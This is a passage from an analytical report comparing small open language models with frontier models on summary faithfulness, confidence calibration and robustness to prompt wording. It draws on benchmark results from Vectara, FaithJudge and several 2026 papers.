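| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 5.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 58 | 5.3% | 9.2 |
| Phi-4, 15B | 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78 | 3.0% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 77 | 1.2% | 1.6 |

The correction removes the whole improvement from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, which had fewer flagged summaries because it wrote a third less. Gemma 3 1B also ends up level with Llama 2 7B, despite having a seventh of the parameters. Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B remain clearly better than the 2023 models. After the correction, the ratio between small and OpenAI models falls from about 4 in 2023 to about 2.5 in 2025, so the gap narrowed, but by less than in the raw flag rates.

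### How much the detector matters

Vectara used an earlier detector for its first listing, in November 2023. That detector flagged 5.6 per cent of Llama 2 7B's summaries and 3.0 per cent of GPT-4's, a gap of 2.6 points. With the later detector, the gap between them is 9.5 points. The average summary lengths in the two listings match to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly scored the same summaries with both detectors. If the first detector was right, the gap to close was much smaller.

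Detector errors also make gaps look smaller. Suppose a detector flags a fraction s of unfaithful summaries and, by mistake, a fraction f of faithful ones. A model that is unfaithful in a fraction h of its summaries then has a flag rate of s × h + f × (1 − h). For two models, it follows that:

difference in flag rates = (s − f) × true difference

Tamber and colleagues tested the open version of Vectara's detector against human judgements. They report its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of unfaithful summaries it flags and the percentage of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50. The detector scored 77 on summaries by older, pre-ChatGPT models, but only 64 on summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. If the detector flags a fraction s of unfaithful summaries and a fraction f of faithful ones, the measured gap between two models' rates of unfaithful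 summaries is the true gap multiplied by s − f, which equals twice the balanced accuracy (as a fraction) minus one. A true gap of 10 points would therefore appear as about 5 points between the older models and 3 between the newer ones.

This calculation assumes that the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's summaries. If the detector misses more of the subtle errors in fluent writing, the calculation will understate the error rates of the models that write most fluently.

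### The harder documents

By 2025 so many models had very low flag rates that the test could hardly separate them. Late that year Vectara introduced a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult texts, including a technical manual on how a chip's pins determine the way it starts up. The new instruction forbids inference and the use of the model's own knowledge. It also limits the summary to a fifth of the original length and gives the model a sentence to use if it cannot summarise the text.

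The ranking of the models changed sharply. GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all had flag rates above 10 per cent, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, had the lowest rate among widely used models, at 3.3 per cent.

Small models still had the advantage in March 2026. Vectara's listing for that month puts GPT-5.4 nano at 3.1 per cent, Phi-4 at 3.7 and Gemma 3 12B at 4.4. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives March figures of 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the leading large models. Taken at face value, these figures show that the same-date gap had reversed, with Gemma 3 12B ahead by about 6 points.

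Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2, both far too big for a gaming graphics card, were close behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when the new set came out, so the reversal does not mean that being small makes a model faithful. Small models are roughly level with large models like these and ahead of the large reasoning models.

Phi-4's score also leaves out many articles. It summarised only 80.7 per cent of them, and Vectara's chart of the leading models at the launch excluded any with an answer rate below 95 per cent. To have the same overall rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Phi-4 would have had to be unfaithful on this percentage of the articles it skipped:

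(10.4 − 0.807 × 3.7) / 0.193 ≈ 38

That is ten times its rate on the articles it did summarise, so skipped articles are unlikely to explain the entire difference, though they could explain a good part of it. Vectara found that flag rates rise with an article's length and difficulty, and Phi-4 can take in only about 16,000 tokens, half the length of the longest articles.

### Whether reasoning adds material

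Reasoning models might do badly at this task because they work out what a text implies and then include it in the summary. In a proof that habit is useful, but Vectara's instruction forbids it. Some comparisons between related models on the original documents support this explanation:

| Without reasoning, or with little | Flag rate | With more reasoning | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
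| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% |

The rate rose greatly in the first two pairs, although QwQ also wrote summaries three times as long as Qwen2.5's. Claude's rate hardly changed, and GPT-5's fell by more than two-thirds. Reasoning models also did better in other tests. HKU Business School compared 37 models in *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* and found that reasoning models such as Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) were better at avoiding hallucinations.

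The effect of reasoning evidently depends on how a developer trains the model. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, which do very well on the harder articles, answer without reasoning first. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have a reasoning mode, so a newer generation of small models could score worse than an older one on Vectara's test even if it is better at almost everything else.

### Additions that are true

A true addition can still be unfaithful to the source document. For example, a summary might name Emmanuel Macron when the 2024 news story it summarizes refers only to "the French president."

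FaithBench is a collection of summaries in which people marked the errors by hand. These annotators labelled an addition "benign" if general knowledge supported it, "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or had no support, and "questionable" if they could not decide.

Vectara's flag rate does not distinguish between true and false additions to a document. A frontier model has more stored facts to add than a small model, and those facts are more likely to be right, so some of its flagged summaries may do an ordinary reader no harm. They could still mislead a lawyer who needs to know what a contract itself says. A low flag rate also does not mean that a model's own knowledge is sound. Phi-4 has one of the lower rates on the harder articles, but it gives 70 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience.

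HKU Business School also found that the models it tested were generally good at keeping to a supplied text but weaker on factual accuracy.

### A judge with marked examples

Tamber and colleagues developed a more accurate scoring method, FaithJudge, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort to score each new summary. It also gives o3-mini other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked and explained the errors.

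The researchers tested FaithJudge on 75 FaithBench articles, each with ten summaries that people had annotated. They gave it nine of the summaries with their annotations and had it judge the tenth. It caught 81 per cent of the summaries with unwanted additions and passed 87 per cent of the faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent. The best method without annotated examples scored 69 per cent. FaithJudge also came closer to the human ranking of the ten models. It put 6 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard.

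Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) applies the method to 46 models and 511 tasks. Besides summarising, the models answer questions from supplied passages and write overviews of local businesses from structured data such as opening hours, ratings and customer reviews. Most flag rates are much higher than on the original leaderboard, partly because the researchers chose sources on which at least one earlier model had made an error.

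The two tests disagree about size. The Qwen2.5 family shows this most clearly, because it has seven sizes from one generation:

| Qwen2.5 model | Original leaderboard | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | 15.8% | 66.7% |
| 3B | 7.0% | 56.0% |
| 7B | 2.8% | 38.6% |
| 14B | 4.2% | 29.0% |
| 32B | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| 72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |

Scores on the original leaderboard stop improving with size at 7 billion parameters, but on FaithJudge they keep improving up to 32 billion, where the flag rate is half that of the 7-billion model. The Llama models also improve with size on FaithJudge, with flag rates falling from 67.7 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 28.4 at 8 billion and 16.4 at 70 billion.

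Much of the difference comes from the type of task:

| Model | Overall | FaithBench summaries | Other summaries | Questions | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 19.4% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 38.9% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4, 15B | 17.0% | 44.4% | 8.0% | 4.3% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat (Zhipu AI) | 25.4% | 38.9% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 47.3% |
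| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 38.4% | 61.1% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 75.3% |

On ordinary summaries, Llama 3.1 8B is within 3 points of GPT-4o, and GLM-4-9B is slightly ahead of GPT-4o. GLM-4-9B also had a marginally lower flag rate than GPT-4o on the original leaderboard. When the models write business overviews from structured data, Llama 3.1 8B makes errors in half of them and GPT-4o in a fifth. Without these overviews, Llama's overall error rate would be 18.8 per cent, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 17.5. An 8-billion-parameter model is therefore almost as reliable as those two large models for shortening a news story, but not for writing a report from a database.

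Phi-4, a small model with around 15 billion parameters, does well on both tests. Out of 511 responses, it had only six more flagged as unfaithful than GPT-4o, and its overall flag rate was lower than that of o3 or Claude Opus 4 without reasoning. It matched several frontier models, but not the best ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, had a flag rate little more than a third of Phi-4's.

FaithJudge's July 2025 list includes no Gemma or Qwen3 models and only one generation of small Llama models. It measures the gap at one date better than the original leaderboard does, but it cannot be used to confirm that the gap has narrowed since 2023. The judge also flagged fewer summaries by Mistral and Qwen models than the human annotators did, so the gap for those families may be wider than the scores indicate.

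### Beyond English

All of these tests were in English. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Each model answered questions about Wikipedia articles that contained the answers word for word. A small classifier then marked every token of the response as supported or unsupported. The researchers had trained it on correct answers and on versions in which GPT-5-mini had changed names, dates or numbers.

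The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported token. Deep Cogito, an American company, built its two models on Qwen and Llama.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito 32B (Qwen) | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B (Llama) | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

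Qwen3-0.6B is 5 points behind Qwen3-14B in English, 40 points behind in Danish and 34 in Icelandic. On Vectara's English news stories, its flag rate was 3.7 per cent, the same as that of the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5. Its faithfulness in English evidently does not carry over to languages that were rarer in its training text, perhaps because it has to understand an article before it can keep to it.

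Extra size matters much less among the larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model does about as well as the 70-billion one in every language, and the 12- and 14-billion models are well behind them only in Icelandic. The study did not include a frontier model, so its results show how models in different size bands compare with each other but not with frontier models.

The comparison between languages is less certain than the comparison between models. Thoresen and Smart tested the classifier in Danish and German, where it labelled about 90 per cent of tokens correctly, but warn that it may wrongly flag correct answers more often in languages with less training data. Such errors could inflate every figure in the Icelandic column. They are less likely to explain the difference between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B, because the same classifier checked both models' answers to the same questions.

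## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that makes mistakes is easier to use if it marks its doubtful answers. If it says it is 30 per cent sure, the user knows to check the answer and still gets a guess that a refusal would have withheld. Small models are poor at this by default, because they state about the same high confidence as larger models but are right less often. Training can correct much of the problem, even in a model with 4 billion parameters. It is much less clear whether successive releases have improved, because hardly anyone has measured this.

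### Two measures of calibration

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. Researchers sort the answers by stated confidence, usually into ten bands, and take the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b the number in band b. The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

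Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five at 90 per cent and five at 60 per cent:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90 per cent confidence contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 60 per cent, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total across the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

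A user also wants the right answers to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The six right and four wrong answers above form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

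Good calibration does not require good ranking, or even much knowledge:

| Model | Right out of ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Says "60 per cent" every time | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Says "10 per cent" every time | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The model that gets one answer in ten right is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score, because it correctly expects to fail.

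### Confidence in probabilities and in words

Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter B serves as the confidence in option B. Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure, because "Joseph Roth" and "It was Joseph Roth" are the same answer but split the probability between them. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "yes". Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works through any chat window, but the number is generated text rather than a probability read from the model.

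Early results favoured large models. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the yes-or-no method in 2022, found that calibration improved with size. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites an early test in which GPT-3 gave better calibrated confidence than BERT, an older and smaller model, even though BERT had been trained for the task.

Training from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, distorts the model's internal probabilities, according to a 2024 finding cited in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) describes a 2023 study which found that, in models with this training, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than token probabilities. Stated confidence was still usually too high. Newer kinds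 of reinforcement learning can make calibration worse again, according to *Position* (2026).

Later work also questioned whether large models are better calibrated. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and its accuracy a is lower, its ECE is q − a. A larger model that also gives every answer confidence q gets a lower ECE just by answering more questions correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, removed this effect from comparisons between small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. One of their methods reweights the larger model's right and wrong answers so that its accuracy equals the smaller model's. Removing the effect changed which model of the pair was better calibrated in 0 to 53 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method and the type of confidence.

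The unadjusted figure still matters because users see the same false assurance whatever its cause. The adjusted figure is a better measure of whether large models estimate their own limits more accurately, and their lead on that measure is much less certain.

### The same confidence at every size

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions from two tests and state their confidence. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 per cent on both tests. The figures below are for school science questions.

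| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.52 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.49 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.55 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.66 |

The larger models are better calibrated because they are more accurate than the smaller ones, while their confidence is nearly the same. The gap between confidence and accuracy widens again on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.211.

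For the correction, Shen used 200 practice questions to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. This made the 0.5-billion-parameter model about as well calibrated as the uncorrected 14-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model still got two-thirds of the questions wrong. Because the curve always rises, it cannot change how the answers rank by confidence, and the smallest model's confidence scores still barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

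That limits what a user can do with the corrected numbers. Shen looked for confidence thresholds above which a model could answer alone with a statistical guarantee that at most 20 per cent of its answers would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, all with Qwen2.5 7B or 14B. None had one when the limit was 10 per cent.

Newer small models show a similar pattern on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their chance of completing computer tasks before starting them. On a set of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B predicted a success rate of about 80 per cent and achieved 42 per cent, while the large open model GLM-5.2 predicted about 86 per cent and achieved 73 per cent. On one task from a harder set, both models predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B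 in none.

GLM-5.2 was also better than Qwen3.5-9B at recognising successful attempts. When each model picked the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-5.2's pick was correct 65 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-9B's 54 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a random pick.

Kapikiran and colleagues found no such advantage for large models when they used the yes-or-no method on short factual answers. On medical entrance exam questions, Ministral 3 3B got 20 per cent right and GPT-4.1 got 42 per cent, but their AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.64. Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.67. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model scored 0.50 with this method and 0.74 with plain token probabilities, so the method can affect AUROC more than the model does.

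Small models may therefore contain more information about their own errors than is reflected in their stated confidence. The evidence is indirect, since Shen tested different models on different questions, and GPT-4.1 was well behind the frontier by 2026. An AUROC of 0.65 is also weak, because a wrong answer ranks above a right one about a third of the time.

### A composite score for ten open models

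In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) combined calibration with two other properties: how well accuracy holds up when the question is changed, and how well a model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. They tested ten open models on five question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading, medicine and science.

Mistral-8x22B was the best calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031, and Falcon-7B was the worst, with 0.062. Adversarial inputs, in which a program swaps key words for synonyms chosen to mislead the model, reduced accuracy by 11.2 per cent on average. The loss was 6 to 7 per cent for Mistral-8x22B and DeepSeek-R1, and more than 10 per cent for Falcon-7B and the small Llama 3 model.

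Salla and colleagues concluded that size alone does not determine calibration. Their results for two models of the same size support this, since Mistral-7B's ECE of 0.044 is well below Falcon-7B's. But their list of sizes understates two of the large models, which obscures how much size might matter. It gives Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, as 15 billion, and Qwen3-235B as 22 billion, which is only its active count. If size is measured by total parameters, the five worst-calibrated models are the four small ones and one large one, Kimi K2.

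The composite scores are unreliable. The formula for the calibration part, 1 − ECE / (highest ECE), gives Mistral-8x22B 0.50, but the published value is 0.91. Falcon-7B's three parts average 0.31, but its published composite is 0.52. The ECE figures do not depend on these formulas, though they span only 3 percentage points from best to worst.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If overconfidence is a learned behavior, training should be able to change it without making the model larger. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

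They first used the penalty that OpenAI's researchers had proposed for wrong answers, telling the model a different confidence threshold for each problem. It did not work. The model took little notice of the threshold and declined too often even when mistakes cost nothing. They then had the model state a confidence p with each answer, and rewarded it with:

reward = outcome − (p − outcome)²

A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90 per cent scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10 per cent scores −0.01. If the model's stated confidence is p and its true chance of being right is c, the expected reward is 2pc − p², which is highest when p equals c. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by solving more problems and stating its real chance of success.

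The training set contained about 17,000 mathematics problems. The researchers tested the trained model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of a kind not included in the training. The table gives a smoothed version of the ECE.

| Model | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
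| Qwen3 4B, original | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

With the ordinary reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right, accuracy rose by 7 points and calibration error fell by the same amount, so the model's average confidence must have stayed at about 92 per cent. The confidence reward brought the error down to nearly GPT-5's level, and the small model became much better than GPT-5 at ranking its own solutions. However, the small model was tested on the kind of problem it had trained on, whereas the frontier models had no special preparation.

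Part of the skill carried over to factual questions. Wu and colleagues describe the small model's calibration on SimpleQA as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its error matches only Gemini's, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 did clearly better. With a calibration error of 0.46 and an accuracy of 6 per cent, the small model was still about 50 per cent sure of its answers on average. A program that attached "6 per cent" to every answer would have had almost no calibration error, so the improvement in ranking, from 0.56 to 0.70, is the stronger sign that a general skill carried over.

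The researchers take up OpenAI's suggestion that complete ignorance is easier to recognise than partial knowledge. They argue that self-assessment is hardest for a model that gets about half the questions right, and easier for one that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Their results fit this poorly. The model knew only 6 per cent of the answers on SimpleQA, so it should have found self-assessment easy there, yet its calibration was far worse than in mathematics, where it solved about 40 per cent of the problems. Ignorance may be easy to recognise in principle, but this model had not fully learned to recognise it outside mathematics. Phi-4's training to decline trivia questions also carried over poorly to other subjects.

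### Errors that build up within an answer

A long answer contains many claims, and an early mistake can affect later ones. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that bigger models are less reliable because their errors build up faster within a response and are harder for the models to detect.

Chakrabarti had eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families write long answers without a supplied text. Claude, with web search for two of the three sets of questions, divided the answers into claims and checked each one. A statistical model then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of a response to its end. The main measure, "knowledge degradation", is the relative rise:

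degradation = (error rate at end − error rate at start) / error rate at start

The table gives Qwen3's results on a broad range of topics. The approximate error rates at the end are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at start | Degradation | Unsupported at end | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 37.1% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 51.7% |
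| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 59.3% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 65.0% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 68.7% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 75.2% |

Degradation is eleven times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, mostly because the largest starts with so few errors. Its initial error rate of 11 per cent can more than double, which is impossible from the smallest model's 63 per cent. Even at the end of its answers, the 32-billion-parameter model makes less than half as many unsupported claims as the 0.6-billion-parameter model makes at the start.

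The rise is about 9 percentage points for the smallest model, peaks at about 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and is about 17 for the largest. Chakrabarti also reports the change in log-odds, which does not divide by the starting rate. It increases from 0.40 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.00 at 4 billion, then shows no clear trend up to 32 billion, where it is 1.14. These results show that errors accumulate within answers, and more steeply in mid-sized models than in the smallest, which is a much narrower claim than the title's.

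The evidence that one error leads to another has the same limitation. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 74 per cent of the time after a supported claim and 80 per cent after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.71. Even after an unsupported claim, the larger model was less likely to make another than the smaller model was after a supported claim.

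The argument about visibility rests on comparing the smaller model with a stronger one, the "oracle". For each possible next token, Chakrabarti takes the difference δ between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. The average of δ² equals the square of the average δ plus the variance of δ, which he calls risk. The smaller model cannot calculate this risk because it is defined using the oracle's probabilities, and the same would be true of a model of any size.

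In the measurements, a model's uncertainty about the next token jumps when it begins its first unsupported claim, then falls by half in less than one token. Its disagreement with the oracle takes about three to five tokens to fall by half. The model can therefore sound confident again while it is still building on the unsupported claim.

A standard detector, which generates many answers and checks whether they agree, also gave a weaker warning for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run. The warning was 28 per cent weaker for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 34 per cent weaker for the 8-billion-parameter model. These later claims were harder to detect at every size tested, but only slightly more so in the larger models.

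*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that base models' uncertainty drifts further from their actual prediction error as a text gets longer. The drift is about the same regardless of model size, though larger models do somewhat better on computer code.

### Successive versions of one small model

The comparisons above are between different models, not successive versions of one small model, so they cannot show whether small models are improving. Developers could publish calibration figures with each release, but they rarely do. GPT-4's release report included calibration curves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) surveys the main release reports since then and finds no calibration measure in any of them, including those for Llama 3, Llama 4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

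Independent figures are scarce too. Yang and colleagues tested both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, but used one to study size and the other to study reasoning. *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, comes closest to comparing generations. It measures confidence as a margin on a logarithmic scale. Qwen2.5-14B's average margin was 9.5 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, while the difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which had similar accuracy, was 3.1. The smaller difference is not clear evidence of a decline, because the newer model's margins all lie in a narrower range and so the two figures are not directly comparable. The models also differ in size.

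Closed models have a better record. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 of them 200 private four-option questions, some of which only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 per cent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

| Model line | Brier scores, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | 0.191, 0.149, 0.103 |
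| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 0.251, 0.183, 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 0.213, 0.103 |

The large models in this test have become better calibrated, and higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose by less than 2 points while the ECE halved, from 0.141 to 0.069.

Calibration varies among the closed small models. GPT-5 mini and nano scored 0.131 and 0.133, close to GPT-5's 0.117 at its standard setting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the honest guesser and worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.227. Flash-Lite is a cheaper line than Flash, so this is not a clean comparison between generations, but it does show that a recently released model can be poorly calibrated.

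Open small models are currently more overconfident than large models, mainly because they are wrong more often at the same stated confidence. Training with a suitable reward can sharply reduce this overconfidence without changing a model's size, so a future release could improve quickly if its developer trained for it. The evidence doesn't show whether releases since 2023 have already improved, because that would require the same test on successive versions.

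## Stability when the wording or format of a question changes

People rarely phrase questions the way benchmarks do. They make typing mistakes, put the instruction before or after the text it refers to, or ask for the answer in a form that another program can read. Among small models, parameter count poorly predicts how much accuracy a model keeps under such changes. Small models handle paraphrases about as well as frontier models do, but they often handle stray characters worse. They have improved most clearly on school mathematics problems with changed numbers, where a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 nearly matches frontier models.

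### Spread, drop and agreement

Researchers give a model the same questions in several wordings and compare the results in three main ways:

- *Spread* is the model's accuracy with its best wording minus its accuracy with its worst.
- *Average drop* is its accuracy with the original wording minus its average accuracy with the changed ones.
- *Agreement* is the percentage of questions on which two attempts have the same result, both right or both wrong.

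Imagine two models, Cedar and Elm, that answer 100 questions in four wordings:

| Wording | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 80 |
| Instruction moved | 71 | 52 |
| Worked examples added | 69 | 88 |
| No instruction | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Spread | 2 | 36 |
| Average drop | 0 | 13 |

The two models have the same average accuracy, but Elm would score 10 points higher than the other on a benchmark that used only the original wording, and 19 points lower on one that moved the instruction.

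A model's answers can be unstable even when the spread in its scores is small. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 7 right in one wording and questions 4 to 10 right in another. It scores 70 per cent both times, so its spread is zero, but the result changed on six of the ten questions, so agreement is 40 per cent. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with wording, because models often choose tokens partly at random. Repeating a question in identical words shows how much the answers vary without a change in wording.

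Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this instability as a share of the total variation in a model's results:

brittleness = variation within questions / total variation

In the ten-question example, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The six questions whose results changed each have a variance of 0.25 and the other four have none, so the average variance within questions is 0.15. Brittleness is therefore 0.15 / 0.21, or 71 per cent. It would be zero if the model had got the same seven questions right both times.

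Spread also shrinks automatically as scores approach 100 per cent. If a model averages 95 per cent over four wordings, its spread can be at most 20 points, with three scores of 100 per cent and one of 80. If spread falls between generations, it may therefore mean only that the test has become too easy.

### Ten small models and four wordings

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. The main robustness results cover the ten models trained to follow instructions and exclude the five base models.

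Each question came in five variants. The first had a plain instruction and the question, the second put the instruction and the list of possible answers before the text, the third added three worked examples, and the fourth left out the instruction. The fifth changed the answer-format instruction and, on the school science and MMLU-Pro questions, added an instruction to reason step by step first. The table gives the spread over the first four variants, in percentage points. In the first three tests, the model has to identify whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and what topic a news item covers.

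| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics | School science | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 11 | 41 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30 | 16 | 46 | 18 | 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40 | 1 | 46 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 40 | 61 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27 | 11 | 54 | 10 | 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 8 | 3 | 37 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46 | 25 | 49 | 37 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 92 | 54 | 75 | 57 | 26 |
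| Mistral 7B | 50 | 25 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 22 | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Correlation with size | +0.26 | +0.47 | −0.24 | +0.02 | +0.30 |

A negative correlation in the last row would suggest that larger models were more robust. Only one of the correlations is negative, and none is statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B had a larger spread than Gemma 3 1B on all five tests. Phi-4-mini was much steadier on film reviews than Mistral 7B, which is almost twice its size.

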